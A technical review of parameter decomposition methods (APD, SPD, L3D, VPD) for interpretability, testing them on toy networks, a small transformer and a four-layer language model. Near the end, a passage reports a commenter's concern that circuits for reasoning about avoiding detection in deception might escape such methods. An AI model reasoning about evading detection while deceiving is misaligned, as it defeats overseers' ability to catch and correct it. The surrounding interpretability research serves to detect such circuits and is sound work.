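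The papers on APD and SPD do not include this network, so it can't show how the three methods compare when circuits share weights.

### Groups of inputs that always occur together

All the expected mechanisms so far have had rank one, except the identity matrix. To test L3D on larger circuits, Chrisman and colleagues used the same kind of task with 30 inputs in six groups of five. They filtered the data so that the inputs in a group were always present or absent together. They expected six circuits, each of rank five because it handles five inputs.

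The researchers gave L3D eight subnetworks, since training often got stuck when it had no spare ones. With rank-three subnetworks, L3D found one for each group and left two unused. Other ranks gave similar groupings. But rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, which the researchers had not expected.

This does not necessarily mean that the network's circuits have rank one. For a single input, the gradient of each weight matrix has rank one, and L3D approximates it by scaling a fixed subnetwork up or down. L3D cannot adjust the five directions of a rank-five subnetwork separately, so the extra rank brings little benefit. The inputs also favour one direction. If the five strengths are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the direction in which all five are equal accounts for 80% of their average squared length.

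A test that removes parts could give a different answer. If everything except one group's part is removed, that part must transmit five separate strengths to reproduce the group's outputs, but a rank-one part transmits only one combination of them. SPD would therefore probably need several subcomponents per group, although the SPD paper does not include this network.

The expected rank was inferred from the task without examining the trained weights. Five inputs with different effects suggest a rank of five, but the network may have compressed them to fit a narrow hidden layer. An unexpected result may therefore mean that the method is wrong or that the network solved the task in another way. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) tries to avoid this ambiguity by reverse-engineering a toy network first, so that researchers can later use the solution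 to test parameter decomposition.

Examining the weights would still not settle how many mechanisms there are. Each group could be one circuit of rank five or five circuits that the network always uses together, like the steering wheel and speedometer in Filan's example. In a discussion of the language-model decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, one commenter acknowledges that their method, VPD, would also have trouble separating such circuits.

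### How much of the answer went into the settings

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they hoped to find before they chose the settings. The table shows how many parts they expected and how many they allowed.

| Method | Network | Parts expected | Parts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 40 features, 10 dimensions | 40 | 50 |
| SPD | Encoder with 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 | 20 |
| L3D | 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 | 5 |
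| L3D | 10 inputs, 5 hidden units | 10 | 10 |
| L3D | 6 groups of 5 inputs | 6 | 8 |

SPD's result is the most convincing of these because it left 15 of its 20 subcomponents almost empty. In L3D's first two tests, Chrisman and colleagues set the number of subnetworks to the number of expected circuits and the rank to the expected value of one. L3D still had to find which weights belong together, but not how many groups they form. The test with correlated inputs constrained L3D slightly less.

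APD depended most on knowing the answer, because researchers had to find a suitable k for each network. The coefficient of the low-rank penalty also differed, from 0.7 for five features to 20 for 40. Braun and colleagues found the larger toy networks less sensitive to these settings, which gives some hope that the problem shrinks as networks grow.

SPD has no k, but its importance coefficient also changed, from 0.003 for five features to 0.0001 for 40. Part of this thirtyfold difference is probably because the squared error is averaged over eight times as many outputs, so an error in any one of them counts for less. The researchers also changed the exponent in the importance term from 1 to 2, though they expect many values would work.

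In larger networks, researchers can still tune the coefficient using mechanisms they already know or have inserted, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests. However, recovering a mechanism they used for tuning is not independent evidence that the decomposition is right. A setting that recovers an inserted identity matrix may also be wrong for mechanisms the network rarely uses.

Chrisman and colleagues tuned L3D much less. They kept the top tenth of the numbers in each batch for every toy network, even where they thought this was too few, and used the same learning rate and training schedule throughout. They chose the ranks "somewhat arbitrarily". Their results are less likely to depend on settings chosen to produce the right answer, although they still based the number of subnetworks on the number of circuits they expected. A stricter test would be to give the trained network to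 someone who did not know how many circuits to expect.

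## Toy tests with nonlinear and multi-layer computation

The toy networks described so far apply a nonlinear function only to their final output. Researchers have also tried parameter decomposition on networks that apply nonlinear functions partway through, sometimes over several layers. These networks are more like real ones, but it is harder to be sure what they have learned.

### Squaring five numbers

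Chrisman and colleagues trained a network to square each of five sparse inputs between −1 and 1. The network has four hidden layers of ten neurons and uses the GELU, a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU. They expected five circuits, one per input, but had no firm expectation about each circuit's rank.

L3D, using five rank-two subnetworks, found one subnetwork for each input. The reconstruction error was 32%, so the reconstruction missed about a tenth of the gradients' squared length. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to their choice of k. They kept a tenth of the numbers in each batch. With five subnetworks, that allows an average of only half a subnetwork per input, and they think keeping a fifth or more would have suited this network better.

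Further runs used 3, 5, 10 and 15 rank-one subnetworks. With three subnetworks, L3D could cover only three of the inputs. Larger sets gave lower errors, and each subnetwork still specialised in a single input. But going from 5 to 15 subnetworks also raised the average number L3D could use per input from 0.5 to 1.5. These runs therefore can't separate the effect of having more subnetworks from that of a looser limit on how many are used per input, whereas runs that changed only k could have.

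L3D uses only gradients at the trained weights, so this network is a useful test of whether L3D's directions still work when the weights move further from those values. Moving the weights along one subnetwork changed the matching output a lot and the others only a little. Much larger moves began to disturb the other outputs, though the matching one still changed far more. When the researchers moved the weights along several subnetworks at once, the outputs changed almost independently. But they warn that turning a computation off completely is less straightforward here than in the pentagon network.

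The five circuits may also have been easier to separate than the researchers intended. They expected sparse inputs to make the circuits overlap, but each hidden layer has two neurons for every function, and two GELU neurons can already approximate a square. For small x,

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) ≈ 0.8x²

The network therefore had enough neurons to give each input its own. If it did, L3D only had to find circuits that were already separate.

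### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a network that has too few neurons for such a solution. It has 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1 when present, and one MLP with 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed matrix E, whose rows are 100 random vectors of length 1, places the inputs in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and the same matrix reads the outputs from it:

f(x) = E(Eᵀx + W_out ReLU(W_in Eᵀx))

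The target for each output is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual stream already carries xᵢ, so the MLP apparently has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

A naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is present, the average squared error is 1/6, because ReLU(x) is zero half the time and has an average square of 1/3 otherwise. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the loss is half that, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and favoured no input over any other. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They avoided the established term "computation in superposition" because they suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than that term implies.

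They started APD with 130 components, since some always died during training. For each of the 100 inputs, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the network did. To check that these components were separate, the researchers deleted half of them at a time. The error rose a lot if they deleted the components for inputs that were present, but only slightly otherwise. Some components also handled part of a second input, so deleting them raised the error more whenever that input was present. The components were again too weak, mostly because top-k selection sometimes made APD use more components than there were inputs, which spread one input's computation over several.

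*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input, as APD had. But it split the output matrix into only 50, compared with about 100 parts under APD. Nearly all 50 were in use whichever input was present, so they amount to one part of rank 50.

The geometry favours SPD's answer. Subcomponents of the input matrix read from 1,000 dimensions, where 100 random directions have dot products of only about 0.03, while those of the output matrix read from 50 neurons, where 100 activity patterns must overlap much more. Splitting the output matrix by input therefore has the same problem as splitting the identity matrix by feature.

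*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's answer to a badly chosen k. When the researchers set the importance coefficient too high, SPD made the same mistake and split the output matrix into roughly one piece per input. They rejected that result because the importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. Both are reasonable grounds that don't require knowing the right answer in advance. However, the researchers had been unsure which answer was correct for this matrix, and they settled on the rank-50 part after seeing SPD's result. The agreement between SPD and the "ground truth" is therefore much weaker evidence here than it is for the pentagon's columns.

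### Does the network compute what it seems to?

A more serious objection concerns the network itself. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), including one of APD's developers, argued that the network's low loss does not come from computing 100 ReLU functions.

Their argument starts with the residual connection. The random directions in E are not exactly at right angles, so reading the inputs back out gives EEᵀx, which differs slightly from x. To hit the target, the MLP has to correct that difference as well as supply the ReLUs:

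ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EEᵀ

The matrix M mixes a little of every other input into each output. Its diagonal is zero, and its other entries have a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. One would expect this extra requirement to make the task harder.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual stream, trained a plain MLP on ReLU(x) + Mx, and varied M:

| Mixing matrix | Result on sparse inputs |
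|---|---|
| I − EEᵀ, as in the original network | Beats the naive solution |
| Random and symmetric | Almost the same loss as the original |
| Fully random | Similar pattern, also beats the naive solution |
| Zero | Does not beat the naive solution |

The advantage comes from the mixing, since the loss fell almost linearly as the size of M's entries increased from zero. The loss rose again when the entries became large.

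Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual stream was needed only to help training find a good solution. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing its training without the mixing. The loss immediately jumped to the naive level or above, whereas the network should have kept its advantage if it had learned a clever way to compute 100 ReLUs.

A rough calculation suggests why the mixing helps. Suppose only one input is present and all the MLP's input weights are positive, as most are in the trained network. Every neuron is then off when the input is negative and on when it is positive. For positive inputs, the MLP therefore acts as a linear map of rank at most 50, which has to approximate the 100-by-100 matrix I + M. Without mixing, all 100 singular values of that matrix are 1, so the best such map captures half of the total squared size,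 and the loss is 0.083, the same as for the naive solution. With mixing, the singular values range from about 0.3 to 1.5, and the map can keep the 50 largest. Including the error from the mixing it misses on negative inputs, its loss is about 0.064, close to the trained network's 0.06.

This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' input and output weight vectors lay mostly in the span of the top 50 singular vectors of I + M. They also built an MLP without training, by factorising a matrix derived from M so that the input weights were never negative. It beat the naive solution for some sizes of M, but by less than the trained network did, and the two networks' weights looked different. They say they have not fully reverse-engineered the trained network.

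They also explained why Braun and colleagues had seen so little dependence on sparsity. When each input was present more than about 20% of the time, training produced a different kind of network, which gave half of the inputs one neuron each and approximated the rest with a constant offset. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity they trained it on, so they didn't see that there were two different solutions.

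Removing the mixing removes the whole advantage, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation. The network is no longer an example of a method separating more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. Its input matrix is still a valid test, because each input has its own direction and uses a different combination of shared neurons, and both methods recovered those combinations. But this is close to recovering the pentagon's columns, and it is wrong to describe each part as the mechanism for one ReLU when some of its weights correct the mixing. SPD's single rank-50 output part is consistent with, but does not prove, the new account that the MLP approximates one large matrix.

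*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* refers to this work only in a footnote and still describes the network as learning more ReLU functions than it has neurons. A more useful reply came from a commenter on the post by Bhagat and colleagues, who thought squared error was the wrong training loss because computing many things at once gives many small errors. The commenter suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more. For example, one error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same sum of squares, but the sum of fourth powers is 1 for the single error and 0.25 for the four smaller ones.

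In 2026, researchers followed this suggestion. They removed the residual connection, so that no mixing remained, and trained on the fourth power of the error. The network then handled all 100 inputs about equally well, whereas with squared error it learned only half of them. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix approximately reverses this code. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the output switched to the other input every time. Given the sets of neurons, three numbers are enough to rebuild a network whose loss is only 13% higher. This network is a much better test of parameter decomposition than the original because its mechanism is largely known in advance.

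### Neurons in more than one layer

Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons between two MLPs, 25 in each, and kept the same task, to test whether one component could include weights from different layers. APD, with 200 components, again found components that matched single inputs, and these used neurons in both MLPs. However, more components handled two inputs than in the one-layer network.

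*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* repeated this test and added a version with 102 inputs and three MLPs of 17 neurons each. APD had worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers. In both networks, SPD found subcomponents for each input in every MLP's input matrix. The output matrices formed one part, of rank 50 or 51, that spanned all the layers. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers did not understand. The results for both networks varied with the random seed, unlike those for the pentagon.

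SPD does not join the layers itself, so the researchers grouped together subcomponents that were used on the same inputs. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared this method with grouping based on the Fisher matrix. Mayner had predicted that the Fisher-based method would do better, but only grouping by joint use recovered the expected mechanisms.

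These networks have several layers, but their task does not need several steps. Each output requires one ReLU, and the MLPs all add their results to the same residual stream, so they can work in parallel. The tests therefore show that SPD can find a mechanism spread across layers, but not that it can follow a computation in which one layer uses the result of another. The networks also have the same random matrix E and residual connection as the one-layer network, so the objection about mixing should apply to them too, although Bhagat and colleagues examined only one layer.

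### Two steps in a small transformer

An induction head does need two steps. It is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" it predicts "B". In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer on a simple version of this task. The model has two attention layers, with one head in each, and no MLPs. Each 64-token sequence contains a special token, s, once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token, m, that followed the first s.

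The expected solution is as follows:

1. In the first layer, m attends to the token before it and records that this token was s.
2. In the second layer, the final s looks for a token with that record, finds m, and copies its identity.

SPD needed a change to handle sequences because its importance function uses only the activation at one position, and whether a subcomponent matters can depend on the rest of the text. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The two occurrences of "bank" may start with the same vector, but the second matters more for what follows. They put a small attention layer in front of the importance function so that it can use the other tokens. They also added a loss term in which every mask equals the predicted importance, because random masks gave a noisy training signal.

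They allowed 100 subcomponents per matrix. The table shows how many SPD used, and the average number in use at each position.

| Matrix | Different subcomponents used | At first s | At m | At final s | At a random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Key, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Value, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query, layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
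| Key, layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value, layer 2 | 11 | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 |

This matches the two steps closely. The first layer uses its query at m and its key and value at the first s. The second layer uses its query at the final s and its key and value at m. The last matrix needs more subcomponents, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens m is, while the others only have to signal that a token is in the right place.

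In the first step, the key subcomponent turns a token's position into something that resembles the next position, so m finds its predecessor by matching positions. Removing the position information from m's query reduced m's attention to the first s from 1.0 to 0.09. SPD also needed fewer parts than a version of SVD that removed the least useful singular directions one at a time.

The result for the first layer's attention fits less well. Using only the subcomponents it classified as important, SPD reproduced the second layer's attention pattern almost exactly, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but the divergence for the first layer was 0.385. Most positions in the first layer have no effect on the final answer, so the training loss doesn't penalize SPD for changing their attention. The discrepancy would be harmless if it were confined to those positions, but the KL divergence is averaged over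 positions, so it can't confirm this. Christensen and Smith note that the ground truth is hard to establish even for a transformer this small, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

### Two facts in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD can reproduce the model's outputs through a mechanism the original model doesn't use. Most of the model's weights are not needed for two sentences, so SPD can create, for example, a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly, and then label everything else as unimportant. All the subcomponents together would still sum to the original weights.

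To prevent this, the researchers masked only a random selection of layers at each step and left the rest intact. An invented mechanism then can't depend on its own layer being in use, and it may clash with the original weights elsewhere. This is a sensible remedy, but it only makes invented mechanisms less likely and doesn't rule them out.

SPD used 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were used only for "obe" and "Bryant", and one only for "Woods". Removing their directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. For Bryant, the researchers had to remove both directions to get the full effect, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball.

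They suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. Earlier work had pointed to layers nearer the middle, but they showed that a fact can be edited in a layer that does not store it. When they deleted the whole layer where an edit worked best, the model still named the right sport.

Their evidence also leaves open the possibility that the direction for "Woods" might help the model recognise the golfer, in which case removing it would damage everything the model knows about him. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, but that prompt doesn't test this possibility because it doesn't contain his name. Asking for Woods's nationality would test it.

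Bushnaq and colleagues add that no application of SPD had measured whether the output survives ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### Sixty-four circuits or eight

In some networks, a decomposition can merge unrelated mechanisms without any penalty. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a hand-built network that runs many small circuits in the same layers, one at a time and without error. Each layer is divided into equal blocks of neurons, and each circuit alternates between two blocks from one layer to the next. Alongside the data, the network carries a code for that pair of blocks. The code switches off every block except the one the circuit should use next by adding a large negative bias to the others.

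Every pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, so eight blocks are enough for 8 × 8 = 64 circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues use a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21 to expose a weakness in the losses of SPD and its successor.

The weakness is easiest to see when each block is a single neuron. The weights between two layers then form an 8-by-8 matrix, and the circuit from block i to block j uses only the entry in column i and row j. The natural decomposition has 64 parts, one for each entry. But a whole column also has rank one, so the eight columns are also a valid decomposition. When the circuit from i to j runs, the other seven entries in column i write to blocks that the bias has switched off, so ablating them makes no difference. Both decompositions therefore use exactly one part on each input and have the same importance penalty.

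This doesn't affect the pentagon's columns, because two columns that point in different directions sum to a matrix of rank two. In the ping-pong network, nothing in SPD favours 64 parts over eight. The bit-counting formula that Braun and colleagues used to justify their criteria even favours eight, since naming one of eight parts takes 3 bits and naming one of 64 takes 6.

Bushnaq and colleagues still consider the merged parts wrong, because each is used for eight unrelated circuits and contains more weights than any one of them needs. VPD therefore adds a penalty on subcomponents that are used often. Their argument about the ping-pong network is theoretical, but they saw signs of the same problem in their language model. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the subcomponent's input direction and the other when it pointed the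 opposite way.

The construction is also rather artificial and allows only one circuit at a time. One commenter on the post noticed that a network of this type could use a shortcut, sending a compact description of the chosen circuit to a general-purpose emulator. Another agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up.

### When the right answer is not unique

Braun and colleagues also applied APD to a hand-coded network that computes a gated trigonometric function across several layers. Writing the weights by hand removes one source of doubt, because nobody has to guess what training produced. But even when every weight is known, there may be two defensible ways to count a network's parts, as with the ping-pong network.

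Vigouroux and Sharkey consider another difficulty, redundancy, in which a model has several mechanisms that do the same job and any one would be enough. In Sharkey's example of an attention head, one component was enough to give a position almost all of the attention. If a second component did the same, the importance penalty would favor treating one of the two as unused, although the network computes both. The decomposition would reproduce the output with fewer parts but describe the computation incompletely. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with deliberate redundancy to study this problem, and note that no one has yet solved it, even for methods that decompose a whole network.

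A clear failure on a toy network shows that a method can go wrong even under easy conditions. APD's trouble with the inserted identity matrix, for example, is a good reason to prefer SPD. Success on a toy network is harder to generalize to language models, which may contain redundant or overlapping computations that no single list of parts describes best. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that speaking of a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Researchers can still test, in a network of any size, whether a particular set of weights can be removed without changing the output.

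## Adversarial ablation on a whole language model

SPD tests whether a network needs a subcomponent by scaling it down at random. This was enough for many toy networks. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on language models, they found combinations of supposedly unused subcomponents whose removal made the predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training. They used it to decompose a whole language model, which nobody had done with APD or SPD.

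### A decomposition that explains nothing

Braun and colleagues had already required unused parts to be removable in any combination, and not just all together. Bushnaq and colleagues defend this stricter requirement with a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. For every input x in the training data, someone invents a low-rank component θₓ that gives the network's exact output on x when it is the only component left:

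f(x, θₓ) = f(x, θ)

They label θₓ as important on x and unimportant on every other input. Then they add one last component so that all the components sum to the network's weights, as in the loophole with separate expert networks, and label it unimportant everywhere. Every output is perfect, but building these components takes no knowledge of how the network works, and the components don't help with a new input.

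In a network with a single weight, f(x) = 2x, and 1,000 training inputs, each input's invented component is 2, so the one remaining component has to be −1,998 for the sum to equal the weight. Deleting everything except one input's own component leaves the correct weight of 2, but deleting only the remaining component leaves 2,000, so the stricter requirement rules this decomposition out.

A smaller version of the trick needs only two parts. If the weight is split into 2, 3 and −3, the last two cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing only the −3 changes the output from 2x to 5x. Under the stricter requirement, both parts are important because removing either one alone changes the output. The importance penalty then pushes training toward a decomposition without the pair.

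SPD's random masks would expose both of these fakes, but they are much less effective when the cancellation is spread over many small parts. Suppose the weight is the sum of one part equal to 2, fifty parts equal to 0.1 and fifty equal to −0.1, and only the part equal to 2 is supposed to be important.

| Treatment of the 100 small parts | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | 2 |
| Delete them all | 2 |
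| Multiply each by a random number between 0 and 1 | Usually between 1.4 and 2.6 |
| Delete only the negative ones | 7 |
| Delete only the positive ones | −3 |

Random masks will almost never produce the last two rows, which are about 17 standard deviations from the correct output. The average error stays small, so SPD does little to change the decomposition.

### Searching for the most damaging masks

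VPD keeps SPD's mask formula, m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is a subcomponent's importance. In SPD, r is a random number between 0 and 1. VPD also uses values of r that it has optimised to do harm:

1. Predict the importance of every subcomponent at every position in the text.
2. Run the model with the current masks and measure the KL divergence from its original predictions.
3. Compute the gradient of that divergence with respect to each r, and move each r in the direction that raises the divergence.
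4. Reset any r that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it, and repeat from step 2.
5. Train the subcomponents and the importance predictions to lower the divergence under the resulting masks.

This attack cannot ablate a subcomponent with an importance of 1, because its mask is 1 whatever r is. Running a long attack at every training step would be too slow, so Bushnaq and colleagues keep the values of r from one step to the next and update them only three times per step. The attack could then get stuck at a weak set of masks while the reported loss looks good, so to evaluate a decomposition, they start a fresh attack on each batch of text and run it for longer.

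They also replaced SPD's many tiny importance functions with a single eight-layer transformer. It receives the activations entering all of the language model's decomposed matrices, at every position, and predicts every importance at once, so it can take into account later layers and even later words in the text.

Going by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model. A network this large could do part of the model's computation itself, so the method depends heavily on the masks to prevent that.

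A smaller change stops masks from falling slightly below zero, an error in SPD that made training unstable. This largely removed the spurious splitting that SPD had shown when the importance coefficient was too high.

### The five losses

| Term | Quantity it lowers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial masking | KL divergence under the optimised masks | 0.5 |
| Random masking | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
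| Importance | Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + s), averaged over tokens | 0.0001 |
| Leftover weights | Mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The random term keeps training from stalling early on and from focusing on the worst cases while neglecting the average one. Both masking terms ablate a random selection of the matrices at each step. The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, which increases the penalty on small importances. For an importance of 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.40.

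Δ is whatever remains of a weight matrix after subtracting all its subcomponents:

Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Including Δ makes the parts sum exactly to the weights. But Δ can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore set its importance to zero everywhere, so every attack can ablate it, and also penalise its size with a huge coefficient. In the final decomposition, the mean squared entry of Δ was only 0.0000024, but the penalty still made up 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6.

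The frequency term discourages merging unrelated circuits into one subcomponent, the weakness that the ping-pong network exposed. In the formula, s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over the whole batch, or roughly the number of tokens on which the model uses it. Suppose a subcomponent contains two circuits, each used on 32 tokens, with no overlap. Its frequency term is 64 × log₂65, or 385, before averaging. If the circuits were in separate subcomponents, the total would be 2 × 32 × log₂33, or 323. The importance term is the same in both cases, so the lower frequency term favours splitting.

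In principle, the masking losses keep this from encouraging endless splitting. If a single mechanism were split into one copy for weekdays and another for weekends, each copy would have to do all of the mechanism's work on its own days while the other remained removable, which is impossible when both copies read the same direction of the input.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mainly through experiment, but they also justify it. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes a small error each time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents have to be stored more precisely. If the error grows with the square of the rounding, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number.

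After training, an optional step groups subcomponents into larger components. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, choosing at random among the merges that save the most bits, as measured by the formula Braun and colleagues had proposed. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped saving bits.

This step is the least developed part of the method. It counts subcomponents as used together only when they are used at the same position, so it may fail to connect the query and key of an induction head, which operate on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully and rarely used the groups, since most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Grouping so late also makes the attack stricter than necessary. If an unused mechanism consists of two subcomponents, the attack can remove only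 one of them, which nobody would want to do.

### Four layers, 9,972 parts

The target was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Each layer has six attention heads and an MLP with 3,072 neurons, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million weights, but not the matrix that converts between tokens and vectors.

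They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that each had an average importance above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 subcomponents on each token, or 2.1% of those still alive.

| Layer | Alive | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so SVD would split the six matrices in a layer into up to 4,608 pieces. VPD can use more subcomponents than that, but it ended up with fewer in every layer, although single matrices may have more live subcomponents than their rank. For the model as a whole, the benefit comes more from how few subcomponents a token needs than from how many there are. The 205 in use contain at most 790,000 numbers, under 3% of the number of weights in the 24 matrices.

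### How much of the model survives

If the decomposition were perfect, the model would predict equally well with the unused subcomponents present, scaled down or deleted. The next table shows the cross-entropy loss on new text, with Δ left out in every case.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
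| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep those with importance above 0, delete the rest | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Keep those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Use the importances themselves as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

In the last column, Bushnaq and colleagues convert each loss into training time by finding the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. A value of 11.8% means that the masked model predicts no better than the original did after 11.8% of its training. This is useful because late improvements are small but take a lot of training. The model needed the last 18% of its training to lower its loss by the 0.01 that separates the first two rows.

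The measure is somewhat generous because a model partway through training is still taking large steps, and would reach a lower loss if its training had been planned to end there. The measure also exaggerates the practical difference for some purposes. A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability on average.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* uses a similar conversion to criticise sparse autoencoders. Inserting a state-of-the-art one at a single layer usually makes a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The only published figure Bushnaq and colleagues found for comparison is 10% of the compute, for an autoencoder with 16 million latents in one layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8–27% is for all the layers at once, but the models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is rough at best.

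The row for importances above zero is the most relevant for explaining the model, because an explanation would cover only the 205 subcomponents in use. Deleting the others raises the loss by 0.23, so they are not entirely unused. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily make this figure almost perfect by training on it directly. They don't, because the lookup table would also score perfectly, so the result would prove little.

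### How far an attack can go

The adversarial test gives a less favourable result. It used a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each and optimised the attack's masks for progressively more steps.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. After 20 steps of the attack, the model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense. After 160 steps, it gives high probability to wrong tokens, even though the attack is allowed to ablate only what VPD has classified as unimportant.

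Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible attack. In theoretical models of superposition, a network runs more circuits than it has neurons, and each idle circuit adds a little noise, which mostly cancels across circuits. An attacker who knows the exact input can delete the circuits with negative noise and keep those with positive noise, so that the small errors add up to a large one. Full robustness would require counting all the idle circuits as important, and the description would no longer be short.

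The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the fifty positive and fifty negative parts, where it exposed a fake decomposition. Here it counts against a decomposition that seems right, and the numbers alone don't separate the two cases. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related difficulty in a one-layer transformer. The researchers can trace exactly what each path through the weights contributes when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", but they cannot tell which weights improve its predictions somewhere and which are noise that does little harm.

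To solve this, Bushnaq and colleagues propose looking for masks that do damage on many inputs. Someone who edits a model to remove its knowledge of biology applies one mask to every later input, so a mask that happens to break the model on a single sentence hardly matters compared with one that breaks it on most texts. Their evaluation therefore requires the attack to use one value of r per subcomponent for the whole batch.

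That restriction makes it harder to attribute the figure of 40.2 to noise. Suppose 10,000 idle parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with the signs varying at random from token to token. Deleting all of them typically changes the output by 1, while masks tuned to one token can change it by 50. With a single set of masks for all 65,536 tokens in the batch, the typical change is at most about 1.4, only slightly more than from deleting everything. Real interference is less random than this, and errors can grow as they pass through several layers, so the calculation is only a guide. It still suggests that much of the damage comes from systematic faults in the decomposition. Applying the masks from one batch to new text would test this, because damage due to chance should disappear there.

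The argument against requiring full robustness is therefore sound, but the result is still a shortcoming. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible. For practical purposes, they need a narrower kind of robustness than either random or worst-case masks test. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on one text and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should work on both texts. Otherwise, explanations of single inputs can't be combined into an explanation of the model. They say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for that, and suggest concentrating future attacks on combinations of subcomponents that the model uses on other inputs.

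Choosing a narrower target may reduce the adversarial divergence. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied tPD to the same model to find only the parts that process CSS, the code that styles web pages. With about 7% of the computation, they found 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of which are used per token. The adversarial divergence was 0.45, compared with 0.83 before, but some of the improvement may come from easier text, since CSS is repetitive.

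### Are transformers sparse enough?

In an online discussion of VPD, one commenter doubted that the method would find the circuits that matter most for safety. VPD can separate a model's parts because each part is unnecessary on most tokens, but the commenter expected important circuits to be useful on many tokens. For instance, reasoning about how to avoid being caught in a deception might be needed on one token in 10,000 during the first stage of training, but far more often later if it were driving dangerous behaviour.

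One of the researchers replied that VPD does find parts that the model uses nearly everywhere. In one attention layer, a single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent account for a general tendency to attend to the previous token, and the model uses both on almost every token. The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were always in use. If the model sometimes uses one without the others, separating them lowers the loss, so in theory VPD should be able to do it.

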